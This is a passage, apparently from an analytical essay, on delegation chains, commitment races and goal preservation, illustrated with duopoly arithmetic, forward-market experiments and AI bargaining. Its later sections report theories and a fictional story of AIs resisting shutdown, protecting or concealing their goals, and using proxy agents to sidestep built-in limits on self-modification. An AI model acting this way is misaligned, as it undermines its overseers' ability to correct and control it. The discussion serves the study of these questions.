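Under Katz's result, an owner has no reason to distort her manager's objective when the rival cannot see the contract, so both firms in the duopoly make 10 units.

Economists disagree about how visible real contracts are. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos quote an argument that firms competing for managers probably publicize their terms, and that many countries require listed companies to disclose managers' pay. Katz doubted that such disclosures help much, because they show how much managers received but not the rules that determined the amounts.

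Katz's reasoning also applies one link down the chain. Suppose the rival can see the owner's manager but cannot see whether the manager has appointed anyone else. It expects him to make 15 units and makes 7.5 itself. Making 15 units is the manager's best reply by his own objective, and the outcome is worth 225 to him. If he secretly appointed the sub-manager with an imagined saving of 18.75, the firm would make about 20.6 units and the rival would still make 7.5. That outcome would be worth only 193.4 to him, compared with 253.1 if the appointment were visible.

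The regress in the duopoly therefore requires the rival to see every handover. If the rival can verify the first but none of the later ones, the chain stops after one handover and the owner keeps 112.5. An owner who cannot forbid her manager to re-delegate could protect herself by making sure he can't prove to anyone that he has done so.

The same secrecy can also destroy the value of the first handover. Once the rival has cut back to 7.5 units, the firm would earn about 14.1 more under somebody who maximised true profit. If the rival believes that the owner and manager will manage to bring in such a person secretly with probability x, it makes 7.5 + 2.5x units.

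| Chance of a secret return to true profit | Rival's output | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 112.5 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 109.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 105.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

At even odds, the owner has already lost more than half of the 12.5 that she gained by appointing the manager. A rival should worry that a tough manager will secretly hand over to someone softer, not to someone tougher.

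### Renegotiation

An owner can undo a commitment without a new appointee if she and her manager rewrite his contract and share the gain. Koçkesen and Ok point out that if the owner and manager can renegotiate freely at any time, and both know the same facts, delegation loses all its commitment power, even if the original contract was public.

Renegotiation costs can preserve the commitment. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargain, the tough delegate refuses the low split, which would have given the responder $1. If the proposer offers that split anyway, the responder would like to change the delegate's instructions and take the dollar, but she won't if the change costs her $1 or more. In the duopoly, the commitment holds only if rewriting the manager's contract costs more than 14.1.

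*Commitments with Third Parties* gives a stricter condition for bargaining. A delegator gains from using an agent only if she can cut off further communication between herself and the agent, or between the agent and the opponent. If all three can keep talking, they begin a new three-way negotiation, in which the paper shows that the delegator never does better than she would have done alone. This favours successors that nobody can reach. But a delegator who cannot reach her successor also cannot add a prohibition she forgot to include at the start.

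Koçkesen and Ok mention work by Dewatripont (1988) and by Caillaud and colleagues (1995) in which public contracts may keep some commitment value despite renegotiation if the owner or delegate has private information when they sign.

### When a hidden contract still works

Koçkesen and Ok's main finding is that hidden delegation can matter when the players move in turn. The duopoly manager has to make 15 units, which the owner would regret if the rival did not retreat, but a delegate in a sequential bargain may only have to make a threat. If the threat works, he never carries it out, so his employer has no reason to write a softer contract in secret.

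In their example, a proposer faces a delegate whose contract he doesn't know. He gets $1 for certain if he offers the high split, and $5 if he offers the low one, but only if the delegate's contract is weak. He offers the high split whenever he thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

They extend this to a wide class of sequential games in which one player can hire a delegate. She will hire one if the cost is low enough and if some other Nash equilibrium, in which the outsider still responds sensibly at every point, would give her more. As in the bargain, the outsider must assume that an unexpected delegate is part of a plan. When two firms set their outputs in turn, the second generally has a reason to hire a delegate, but the first does not.

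With the duopoly's figures, the firm that moves second normally faces a rival output of 15 units and earns 56.25. Suppose its owner hires a delegate and pays him only if he makes 10 units when the other firm makes 10, and floods the market until the price falls to cost when it makes any other quantity. If the other firm believes this, it makes 10 units and both firms earn 100. The delegate collects his fee, never has to flood the market, and gains nothing by hiring a delegate of his own. Hidden delegation therefore survives in this game without starting a chain of delegates.

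Outcomes are much harder to predict when both sides can hire delegates. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential games of this kind. Koçkesen and Ok report that when both players hire hidden delegates, they can end up at any Nash equilibrium that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did. An owner deciding whether to start delegating may then have little idea where it will lead.

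### Slightly unreliable observation

A contract may be partly visible, so that the rival can read it but occasionally makes errors. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

A rival that is certain the owner has appointed the tough manager will dismiss any report that she hasn't, and will still make 7.5 units. But an owner who knows this would rather appoint nobody, make 11.25 units and earn 126.6. So the rival can't be certain of the appointment. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is 10 units each, with the rival ignoring whatever it sees.

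Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. If the leader occasionally departs from the tough choice, a surprising report may be true, so the follower has reason to heed it. When observation errors are small, one equilibrium with randomisation is close to the outcome under perfect observation.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two predictions. A leader chose between a tough and a moderate option, and a follower saw a signal of that choice before making her own. If the follower gave way to the tough option, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If both chose the moderate option, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. In each version of the experiment, 20 pairs of students played five rounds with changing partners.

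When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the tough option in the first round and 19 did in the last. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's result predicts a decline instead. The first-round figures suggest that noise made leaders cautious at first, but they learned that followers usually believed the signal. However, the errors came from numbered chips drawn from an urn, so the experiment provides little evidence about followers who suspect that someone has forged the signal.

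A cost of looking creates the same problem as noise. A rival that is certain of what it will find has no reason to pay to look, and an owner whose rival won't look has no reason to appoint the manager. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the commitment were invisible. The commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, since the rival may then learn something new by looking.

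AI systems may face both obstacles. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) models an agent that can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and learn what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested how well language models reason about programs that play games against each other, and the best models scored above 85%. An error rate near 15% would be higher than in Huck and Müller's noisiest version. Code written to mislead may matter more than accidental misreadings.

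### Two demands for 60%

A counterparty that will eventually verify everything may do so only after it has made its own commitment. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can end up with successors that both demand 60% of the same resource, because each AI commits before it can verify what the other has done.

When two AIs are dividing the pie of 100, an AI that has seen no commitment from the other has to estimate the chance that the other has already locked in. If the other AI will otherwise stay flexible, locking in is the better choice when that chance is below 20%. If the other AI will otherwise lock in next, waiting is worth only 40, so locking in is better when the chance is below one third. Two AIs that are each 90% confident that the other has not locked in will therefore both lock in, and both will get nothing.

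Faster verification helps if the AIs commit at unrelated times. If each chose a random moment in the same year, a one-month verification delay would leave about a 16% chance that the second commits before it can see the first's commitment. A one-day delay would reduce this to about 0.5%. But AIs that are racing will both try to commit as soon as they can, so their commitments may be so close together that even a short delay is too long, unless some rule makes them wait.

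Each AI could instead make its demand conditional, and withdraw it if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The next table assumes that verification works and that two AIs with conditional demands both withdraw them and split the pie equally.

| AI's own policy | Other is flexible | Other's demand is conditional | Other's demand is unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 50 | 40 | 40 |
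| Conditional demand for 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Unconditional demand for 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A conditional demand is never worse than staying flexible. But once both AIs can make one, the choice between a conditional and an unconditional demand has the same payoffs as the original choice between staying flexible and locking in. The agenda explains that an AI might still refuse to make its demand conditional because it expects the other AI to see the condition and exploit it by demanding more.

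Yudkowsky's rule would remove that temptation. If an AI withdrew its conditional demand only five times in six, an opponent making an unconditional demand would get about 50 on average, no more than by making a conditional one. But the opponent would have to know this before locking in, so the delay in verification is a problem for this solution too.

The agenda's own proposal is to make clashes less harmful through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs could agree that if their demands clash, they will accept a less destructive outcome than open conflict. Suppose this fallback gives each AI 40, the same as it would have received by conceding. If a fifth of the population has locked in a demand, the fallback raises the average payoff from 48 to 49.6.

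But if AIs choose their demands knowing that the fallback exists, locking in is never worse than staying flexible. Everyone may then lock in and get 40. DiGiovanni recognises this danger, and expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

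## Deadlines and open-ended time

A chain of successors has to end if somebody must act by a known date. Suppose the two firms in the duopoly have to set their output within 30 days and each handover takes a week. Only four handovers fit into that time, so the fourth successor can't appoint anyone else and has to set the output itself. The third successor knows this and picks an appointee suited to the job, the second can work out whom the third will pick, and so on back to the owner. The number of handovers can't exceed the time left divided by the time each one takes.

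If only one firm delegates, a deadline protects its owner. She can earn 112.5 from any known number of handovers as long as everyone can identify the last one, and the deadline makes that possible. She can also wait until there is time for only one more handover, then appoint the manager with an imagined saving of 7.5. He will have no time to re-delegate, so she won't need a veto to stop him.

An uncertain deadline weakens this protection. Suppose the owner must appoint a manager now, and there is an even chance that the manager will have time for exactly one further handover. Her average profit is highest, at 108.2, if the manager imagines a saving of about 2.3. That is between the 7.5 that is best if he must act himself and the zero that is best if he will re-delegate.

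When both firms delegate, a deadline limits the owners' losses, but each owner still gains from making the first handover. With time for four handovers each, both owners end up with 37.2. An owner who skipped the first opportunity but used the other three would get 36, so she delegates at the first. She would earn 56.25 if she could bind herself never to delegate, but otherwise her rival knows that she would gain by appointing somebody at a later opportunity.

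The limit also loosens as handovers get faster. If each takes a day, 30 fit into the month and each owner earns about 7. If each takes an hour, 720 fit and each owner earns about 0.3.

### When no opportunity is the last

Allaz and Vila's result on forward sales relies on the same backward reasoning. Neither firm can retaliate against a forward sale made in the last round before production, so both sell forward in that round. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, they gain nothing by holding back in the previous round, and the same argument applies to every round before it.

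Ferreira (2000), in *Strategic Interaction Between Futures and Spot Markets*, removed the last round of trading. Production still happens at a fixed moment, but the firms can trade halfway to that moment, then halfway through the remaining time, and so on without end. Ferreira shows that they can then avoid forward sales altogether. Each firm sells nothing forward unless its rival does. If the rival does, the firm sells forward at the next opportunity, and then both stop.

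With the duopoly's figures, a firm that broke this arrangement would do best to sell 10 units forward. Its rival would respond by selling 5 forward, and each would sell another 5 at the time of production. The first firm would earn 75 instead of 100. It could have earned 112.5 if its rival had been unable to respond. The threat is credible because the rival would earn 50 by carrying it out and only 44.4 by ignoring the sale.

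Ferreira finds that restraint is only one possible outcome, and that the firms can also settle on any price between the usual duopoly price and the cost of production. To choose among these outcomes, he asks which are renegotiation-proof, meaning that the firms would never both gain by abandoning the plan for another equilibrium. The outcome without forward sales passes this test, and he adds in the version published in 2003 that the competitive outcome, with price equal to cost, fails it. If the firms may also buy forward, they can earn even more. Each buys 7.5 units forward, which gives it an interest in a high price, and then makes only 7.5. Together they produce what a monopolist would, and each earns 112.5.

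A very long chain can therefore produce a quite different result from one with no last round. With a million rounds of forward sales, the firms earn almost nothing, but with no last round they can earn 100 each. The result reverses when we assume that somebody can always respond to a commitment before production begins.

Successors are unlikely to satisfy that assumption if the date of production is fixed. After 20 halvings of a 30-day period, only about 2.5 seconds remain. Any real handover takes some minimum time, so there must be a last handover, and the backward reasoning applies again.

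### When the market itself never ends

In *Forward trading and collusion in oligopoly* (Liski and Montero, 2004), the whole market repeats for ever, and firms can sell forward before each round of production. The firms try to share the monopoly profit, earning 112.5 each. A firm that cheats by producing more than its share earns 126.6 once. Without forward trading, its punishment is a return to ordinary competition, which pays 100 in every later market. With forward trading, the firms sell forward at every opportunity after someone cheats. Each later market has had more forward rounds than the one before, so profits start at 72 and fall towards zero.

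The harsher punishment makes cooperation possible for less patient firms. Without forward trading, cooperation requires a firm to value the next market's profit at least 52.9% as much as today's. With forward trading, the minimum is between 23.8% and 51.2%, and it is lowest when the firms sell nothing forward unless somebody cheats. In that case, the firms avoid starting the regress because they fear where it leads.

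Part of this improvement comes from assuming that firms without forward markets punish cheating only by returning to ordinary competition. Liski and Montero note that these firms could punish it more severely, which would lower the 52.9% to 28.1%. Forward trading still does better, but by much less.

Open-ended competition could even help owners who have already delegated. Suppose two managers each imagine a saving of 6 per unit. If they compete, each makes 12 units and each owner earns 72. If they meet repeatedly and cooperate to serve their own objectives, each makes 9 units and each owner earns 108. The managers see the original market with 36 in place of 30, so they need no more patience to sustain cooperation than the owners would have needed.

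However, a forward contract ends when the firm delivers the goods, and the firms start each new market afresh, whereas an irrevocable successor stays on. If managers punished cheating by appointing tougher sub-managers, those sub-managers would still be in charge in later markets, and a single mistake could do lasting damage.

### Forward markets in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested whether people sell forward as the theory predicts. Le Coq and Orzen (2006), in *Do Forward Markets Enhance Competition?*, put participants in fixed groups of two or four sellers for 30 periods, with one forward round before each production decision. Forward trading made the markets more competitive, though by less than predicted with two sellers and by about as much as predicted with four. Going from two sellers to four increased competition more than adding a forward market did.

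*Competition with Forward Contracts* (Brandts, Pezanis-Christou and Schram, 2003; final version published 2008) reports an experiment modelled on electricity markets. Fixed groups at the University of Amsterdam played 25 rounds with three producers, three producers and a forward market, or four producers. In groups with a forward market, two other participants acted as traders, bidding for the forward units and reselling them. The theory predicted total output of 43 units for three producers, 45 with the forward market and 49 for four producers. Average output came close to these figures, so adding a fourth producer again raised output more than adding a forward market.

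Both experiments had a single forward round, so they test one handover on each side and not a chain. Ferreira, Kujal and Rassenti (2009) allowed more forward rounds in *The Strategic Motive to Sell Forward*. Under a fixed close, two forward rounds came before production. Under an endogenous close, forward rounds continued until a round passed with no sales. They paired students at random, changed the pairs every time, and invited some students back for a second session as experienced players.

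The table gives the average output of two-seller markets as a percentage of the output at which price equals cost. A monopolist would produce 50% of that output. Two sellers would together produce 66.7% without forward trading and 85.7% with two rounds of it.

| Sellers | Fixed close | Endogenous close |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 85.6 | 98.3 |
| Experienced | 62.5 | 81.5 |

Under the fixed close, inexperienced sellers behaved almost exactly as backward reasoning predicts, while experienced sellers learned to leave the forward rounds almost unused. The experienced sellers produced 62.5, which is closer to the 66.7 expected without forward trading than to the monopoly output, although Ferreira, Kujal and Rassenti call it nearly monopolistic. Their output fell to 59.4 in the last ten rounds. In a companion experiment without any forward rounds, experienced pairs produced only 53, so forward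 trading may still have increased competition.

With the endogenous close, sellers could respond to every forward sale, yet they competed harder, the opposite of what Ferreira's theory had shown to be possible. Even experienced pairs made most of their sales forward, though their output had fallen to 79.1 by the last ten rounds. One reason may be that the forward stage ended only if both sellers held back in the same round, so either could prolong it alone. In some sessions it lasted 26 rounds. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the extra chances to deviate mattered more than the extra chances to punish. Their design also differed from the theory because participants traded in whole units, so demand eventually ran out and only a finite number of rounds could matter.

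The effect of experience is less certain than the table suggests. Before their second session, the returning students worked through a tutorial whose first lesson was that the same units earn more if sold later. That lesson may explain their restraint as much as experience does. *Multiple Openings and Competitiveness of Forward Markets* (Ferreira, Kujal and Rassenti, 2016) reports very competitive outcomes under both closing rules among 180 students who had never taken part in such an experiment. The evidence that experienced sellers hold back therefore rests on the 2009 working paper.

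These experiments bear on what owners might do when each can gain by committing. They suggest that people may learn to avoid a damaging race even when a known last round gives them an incentive to join it. They cannot show whether a successor would re-delegate, because nobody handed over control. Students who sold forward still made their own decisions and were paid for the profit on all their sales. A manager with an imagined saving judges the next handover by a different objective from the owner's, so restraint learned by owners would help only if their successors shared it.

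### When changing course gets more expensive

A deadline can also commit players gradually. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav (2008) study players who announce their intended actions for a fixed future date. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the penalty for a change grows as the date approaches. Close to the date, the penalty exceeds anything a player could gain by changing, so everyone is committed.

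In their main example, a firm is considering entering a market, and the firm already there can prepare to fight or not.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | Incumbent 2, entrant −10 | Incumbent 10, entrant 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | Incumbent 5, entrant 3 | Incumbent 12, entrant 0 |

The game lasts from time 0 to time 20, and a player who changes its action at time t loses t. An entrant facing a fight would gain 10 by leaving, so it will leave at any point before time 10. Just before time 5, an incumbent facing entry would start a fight even though it would lose almost 5 by switching, because the entrant would then leave and the incumbent's payoff would rise from 5 to 10. The entrant foresees this and stays out from the beginning, so the incumbent earns 12 without fighting.

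No fixed order of moves gives this result. If the entrant could commit first, it would enter and the incumbent would accept it. If the incumbent could commit first, it would have to fight to keep the entrant out and earn only 10.

Caruana and Einav prove that when two players have frequent chances to change their announcements, the order and timing of those chances almost never affect the outcome. The advantage goes to whoever would gain less by backing down, because that player becomes committed sooner. An incumbent fighting an entrant would gain only 3 by stopping, so it is committed from time 3, while leaving remains worthwhile for the entrant until time 10.

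By the same reasoning, greed can be a disadvantage in bargaining. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie of 100, and changing course would lose each of them the same amount, which rises over time. One can lock in a demand for 65 and the other a demand for 60, and if both persist they get nothing. The greedier agent could still get 40 by giving way, but its opponent could get only 35, so the opponent becomes committed sooner and the greedier agent gives way at the start. If both demand 60, as two identical AI systems might, they become committed at the same moment, and the order of moves matters again. The order can also matter with three or more players.

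When two players have two actions each, at most one of them switches in equilibrium, and only once, no matter how many opportunities they have. That player may deliberately delay the switch, even though switching late carries a large penalty. In another of Caruana and Einav's examples, a player would get only 1 by choosing its best action at the start, because the other player would respond badly. So it announces a worse action, waits until responding is no longer worthwhile for the other player, and then switches, which loses it 7 and leaves it with 6. A counterparty should therefore be wary of treating an early commitment as final while abandoning it could still be worthwhile for the player who made it.

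Rising costs could end re-delegation in a chain of successors well before a deadline does. Unlike a fixed cost per successor, a cost that keeps rising eventually deters any further handover, though a tougher successor might still delegate when its maker would have stopped.

### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol, a proposal for preventing disasters in commitment races, would give the maker of every commitment a short period to withdraw it. The name refers to the steering wheel that a driver throws out in the game of Chicken. Under the protocol, the wheel comes back once, and the driver decides whether to catch it.

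Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that timestamps each one, such as a blockchain or a record kept by an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent that made the commitment submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals that decision only afterwards. The decision may depend on what happens to an earlier commitment but not, under the basic rules, on what happens to a later one.

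Suppose two AIs each publish a demand for 60 out of 100, one a second after the other. Under the protocol, the later AI can decide to withdraw if the earlier demand stands. It then gets 40 instead of nothing, and the earlier AI gets 60. The later AI could still insist on its demand, hoping to frighten the other into withdrawing, but it can't show its decision in time.

The delay could also shorten chains of successors if it applied to every handover. With 30 days left and a delay of 16 days, each side has time for only one handover. Both owners in the duopoly would then earn 72, compared with 37.2 when each handover takes a week.

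The protocol leaves the original race in place, because publishing first is worth 20 more than publishing second. An additional rule lets the AIs negotiate during the delay, so they may improve on a hasty outcome. However, the AI that published first has the stronger bargaining position.

A new race could also begin during the delay. An AI that seals its decision immediately hints that it doesn't intend to withdraw, so each AI might hurry to seal first. To prevent this, the proposal forbids sealing a decision until some time has passed. Agents could also make binding commitments outside the system, so the system works only if commitments within it are easier to make or more credible.

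An AI could also get round the rules by delegating. It could announce publicly that it will not withdraw, then pay a reliable intermediary to seal that decision in its name. To prevent early disclosure, the rules let anyone who learns a sealed decision cancel the commitment, but the other AI would know only the announcement and the intermediary's reputation, not the sealed decision. If it found these convincing, the demand would be credible before the delay had ended, and AIs would compete to hire the intermediary first instead of competing to commit first.

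## Whether the successor's own values favour another handover

Costs, wary counterparties and deadlines can stop a successor that would like to delegate again. A chain of delegation also ends if the successor does not want to continue it, because no other agent would do better by the successor's own objective.

To put this exactly, suppose that an agent has objective u and can build a successor with any objective v from some set. The counterparty sees v and responds to it, the successor acts, and the agent judges the outcome by u. Call the result W(u, v). The objective u is self-endorsing if

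W(u, u) ≥ W(u, v) for every v in the set.

A self-endorsing objective doesn't guarantee a good result for whoever started the chain. The successor that took over the whole market in the one-sided duopoly was self-endorsing, but it left the first owner with nothing.

Few objectives in the duopoly pass the test. When only one firm delegates, an agent that imagines a saving of s on each unit would gain

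(15 + s)²/18

by appointing its ideal successor, as long as s lies between −15 and 15. The gain is zero at −15, where the agent imagines so large an extra cost that it makes nothing. Above 15 the formula changes, because the rival runs out of output to give up, but some gain remains until s reaches 30. No imagined saving between −15 and 30 is self-endorsing, so an owner can't end the chain by choosing a manager with a milder distortion.

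### Why agents usually keep their goals

Many writers on AI expect capable systems to resist changes to their goals, which suggests that self-endorsing objectives should be common. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical objectives they maximise. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the reasoning with an AI that wants paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The AI has to judge the switch by its current goal, and a thumbtack maker would produce few paperclips.

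*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes keeping one's final goals as a common example of a convergent goal, one that helps achieve a very wide range of other goals. The tendency to preserve goals may be weaker than Omohundro supposed. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow found that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards preserving those desires but don't guarantee that it will.

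Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy or utility function that will govern its next step. What it does with this freedom depends on how it values the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, so it does best by adopting one that gives every outcome top marks.
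- An "ignorant" agent overlooks the effect of a modification on its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the effect and judges it by its present utility function. If it starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts does equally well by its original goal.

One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. The hedonistic agent would set its utility permanently to the maximum. The realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because using it would make its future self win fewer games.

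The proof for realistic agents assumes that the world responds to what the agent does but not to changes in its policy or goals. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption. It matters a great deal for strategic delegation, because the duopoly rival cuts its output when it sees that someone with a different objective has taken over. The owner who appoints a tough manager and the realistic chess player both judge a change by the goal they have now. The owner reaches a different answer only because her rival sees the change and responds to it. So the usual argument for goal preservation gives no reason to expect a successor to refuse to delegate again. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a further condition for the argument, that the agent's reward function must not endorse modification.

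Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes three exceptional cases in which a system would want to change its utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for storing a different function. It might take up so much memory that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile. The third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves commitment. The system might add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, and reveal this to an opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro treats all three as oddities, but Shulman's case is the normal one for an agent that delegates in order to commit.

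Miller and colleagues ask why an agent would need to change its goal. If the modified agent's behaviour would better serve the old goal, the agent could apparently adopt that behaviour and keep the old goal. They answer that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing the goal. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless the scan shows that your goals have changed. They conclude that an AI will usually want to change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and if others can at least partly observe the function.

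They also tell a story in which the changes repeat. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't want its programmers to switch it off, so it gives half the weight in its utility function to their wishes. It later cuts the share for paperclips to a third to reassure the rest of humanity, and then adds a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. Each change serves the goals the AI has at the time, and after each one it defends its new goals. It even searches itself for hidden code its earlier self might have left to restore the old ones. Eventually it meets thousands of rivals, and competition drives all the survivors towards nearly the same utility function, in which paperclips have only a small weight.

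The story is fiction, but in it the chain ends because no further change would win better treatment from others. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to start such a chain, since it needn't worry about how they treat it. The story also shows how little of the first goal may survive a series of changes that each looked worthwhile.

### Successors that would keep the job

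A distorted objective can be self-endorsing if the first handover already secures everything that a visible commitment could. Suppose that a raider can seize goods worth 20 to their owner and 10 to himself. Retaliation would cost the owner 5 and the raider 30. An owner who cares only about her losses would not retaliate, so he raids. If she appoints a guard who also values revenge at 6, the guard would retaliate, so the raider stays away. The guard would gain nothing by appointing a successor with a different objective, since a fiercer one would only deter the same raid and a softer one would let it happen. The duopoly manager does gain from delegating again, because a further commitment can still make his rival cut output.

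A stronger taste for revenge would create a different problem. A guard who valued revenge at 30 would prefer being raided and retaliating to not being raided, since he would come out 5 ahead. Raiders wouldn't attack a guard they knew would retaliate, so he would try to hide his objective, and the deterrent would fail.

The duopoly owner could instead give her successor her own objective, true profit, and add a duty to keep the commitment. Suppose the successor counts any output other than 15 units as a loss of 30. That loss is larger than the 14.1 the successor could gain by cutting output to 11.25 units once the rival has retreated, and larger than the 25 it could gain by cutting output to 10 if the rival stayed at 10. If the loss were only 20, the rival could stay at 10 and the successor would give way.

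This successor has no reason to appoint a tougher one, because no visible commitment could earn more true profit than the 112.5 it already makes. Its objective is self-endorsing, and the owner gets everything she wanted from the handover. The duty makes the successor produce 15 units but, unlike an imagined saving, doesn't make it want more.

However, the owner has to specify the duty so that it also covers what later successors do. If she set it at 12 units, the firm would earn 108, but a successor that felt bound only in its own conduct could gain 4.5 by appointing someone to make 15. It might also wait until the rival had cut back and then quietly pass the job to someone who would make 11.25. Omohundro expects this kind of evasion, and suggests that an AI designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code might build proxy agents to do it instead.

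A manager's objective can also include a preference for keeping that objective in charge. If the manager with an imagined saving of 7.5 counted a handover to someone with a different objective as a loss of 30, he would keep the job, since appointing his ideal sub-manager is worth only 28.1 to him. A sub-manager with a saving of 18.75 would have to count the handover as a loss of more than 56.3. But this preference prevents only appointments. The manager could still sign a public contract for 22.5 units, which would hurt the owner just as much.

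An agent that follows updateless decision theory may not need separate commitments, because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned its situation.

### Surrogate goals and their regress

Writers on AI conflict have discussed this regress most directly in work on surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed these goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

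In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent, Alice, who wants money but cares even more about survival. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him, so she changes her utility function to also care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Ideally, Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if the bargaining fails, Bob makes a harmless sphere rather than killing her. Such spheres hardly ever occur otherwise, so her new goal seldom interferes with the rest of her life.

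Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. He also worried that an error could reverse the sign of an AI's utility function, so that the AI seeks the worst outcome instead of the best. Its designers could define the worst outcome as the existence of a piece of paper with a certain code written on it. An AI with this error would then cover the universe in paper, which would be no worse than covering it in paperclips.

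Yudkowsky rejects the idea because the patched utility function is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with that function would want to change it. The AI could work out that nobody would produce the dreaded paper unless the AI dreaded it, so it would delete that part of the utility function from its successor. Baumann accepts that Alice might want to delete her surrogate goal, but adds that she might instead adopt another one, because she now really cares about platinum spheres and has a reason to protect them from threats.

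Deletion and repetition are different failures. Suppose Bob always demands 10 from Alice and threatens whatever her successor minds most. The successor pays nine times in ten, and otherwise Bob carries out the threat. Under Alice's original goals, the harm from his original threat is 100. She makes her successor rate the sphere as slightly worse, at 101, and a second surrogate would be rated slightly worse again, at 102.

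| What the successor cares about | Average loss by Alice's original goals | Average loss by her goals with the sphere added |
|---|---|---|
| Original goals only | 19 | 19 |
| Original goals and the sphere | 9 | 19.1 |
| Original goals, the sphere and a second surrogate | 9 | 9 |

By her original goals, Alice gains 10 by adding the sphere. Once she has added it, deleting it would gain her only 0.1, because Bob would go back to threatening her original goals, which she still cares about. But deletion would set her original goals back by the whole 10 that the surrogate had saved. She would gain more from deletion if she minded the sphere far more than she needs to. If she put it at 200, for example, she would gain 10. She would also gain more if the surrogate attracted extra threats, which is another reason for Baumann's advice to choose a surrogate that is no more attractive to threaten than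 the original goal. In Yudkowsky's example, the piece of paper is the worst possible thing, so the AI might gain a great deal by deleting that surrogate.

Alice has a far stronger reason to repeat the handover. By her modified goals, adding a second surrogate gains her 10.1, about as much as the first gained her by her original goals, and her next successor would have a similar reason to add a third. Her loss by her original goals stays at 9, so the chain could continue indefinitely without harming the first delegator, provided that each new surrogate works and takes few resources to add. In the duopoly, by contrast, the manager's next handover harmed the owner.

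The harm might come from Bob expecting a successor to replace the sphere instead of adding to it. He may then think that a threat to make spheres would no longer work by the time he could carry it out. That would give him a reason to threaten the original goals, since every successor keeps those.

Yudkowsky suggests a second patch that would make deletion less attractive. The designers could choose an event they don't otherwise care about but that would probably happen at least once anyway, and give it enough weight that the AI would make a small effort to prevent it. If the AI deleted this goal from its successor, nobody would prevent the event. The patch wouldn't stop repetition, though, because a successor with a second surrogate goal could also keep preventing the event.

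It also conflicts with Baumann's aim of choosing something so rare that it never interferes. But some interference may be useful. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people often infer what an agent cares about from what it does. If Alice frequently takes care to avoid death and never does anything about platinum spheres, Bob will believe she has the first goal and doubt she has the second. She may have to spend resources on preventing spheres to convince him, and do so again for each new surrogate. If she lost more than about 10 each time, she would have no reason to repeat the trick. AI systems whose goals were transparent to everyone wouldn't need to convince anyone this way, so they could repeat the trick using fewer resources.

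Once Alice cares about spheres, she could also keep quiet about it. Baumann notes that revealing her new goal may invite threats against it, so she should announce the change before she makes it. A successor that received the goal from its maker would have the same incentive to hide it from any threatener who didn't already know.

### Ways to keep a surrogate goal

Baumann responds to the regress by suggesting that Alice could commit to never changing her utility function again, perhaps by caring intrinsically about keeping the modified version. In the example, she would have to value keeping it at more than 10.1. She would then neither delete the modification nor repeat it, so Baumann doesn't regard Yudkowsky's objection as insurmountable.

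Baumann also suggests a dormant surrogate, which Alice would start to care about only when somebody threatens her. Until then she keeps her original goals. Judged by those goals, the arrangement saves her 10, so she has no apparent reason to remove the trigger. Keeping the surrogate dormant also shortens the time in which she might want to delete or repeat it. However, the arrangement requires a reliable way to recognise threats, and Baumann expects it will be difficult to distinguish them from offers of mutually beneficial trade.

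Alice may need only a more limited change than a new goal, which DiGiovanni calls a concession-equivalent policy. Under this policy, she is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against her original goals. If the surrogate threat is slightly easier for Bob to carry out, he prefers it. When Bob isn't sure that she will follow the policy, she can make surrogate threats even more attractive to compensate him for the risk.

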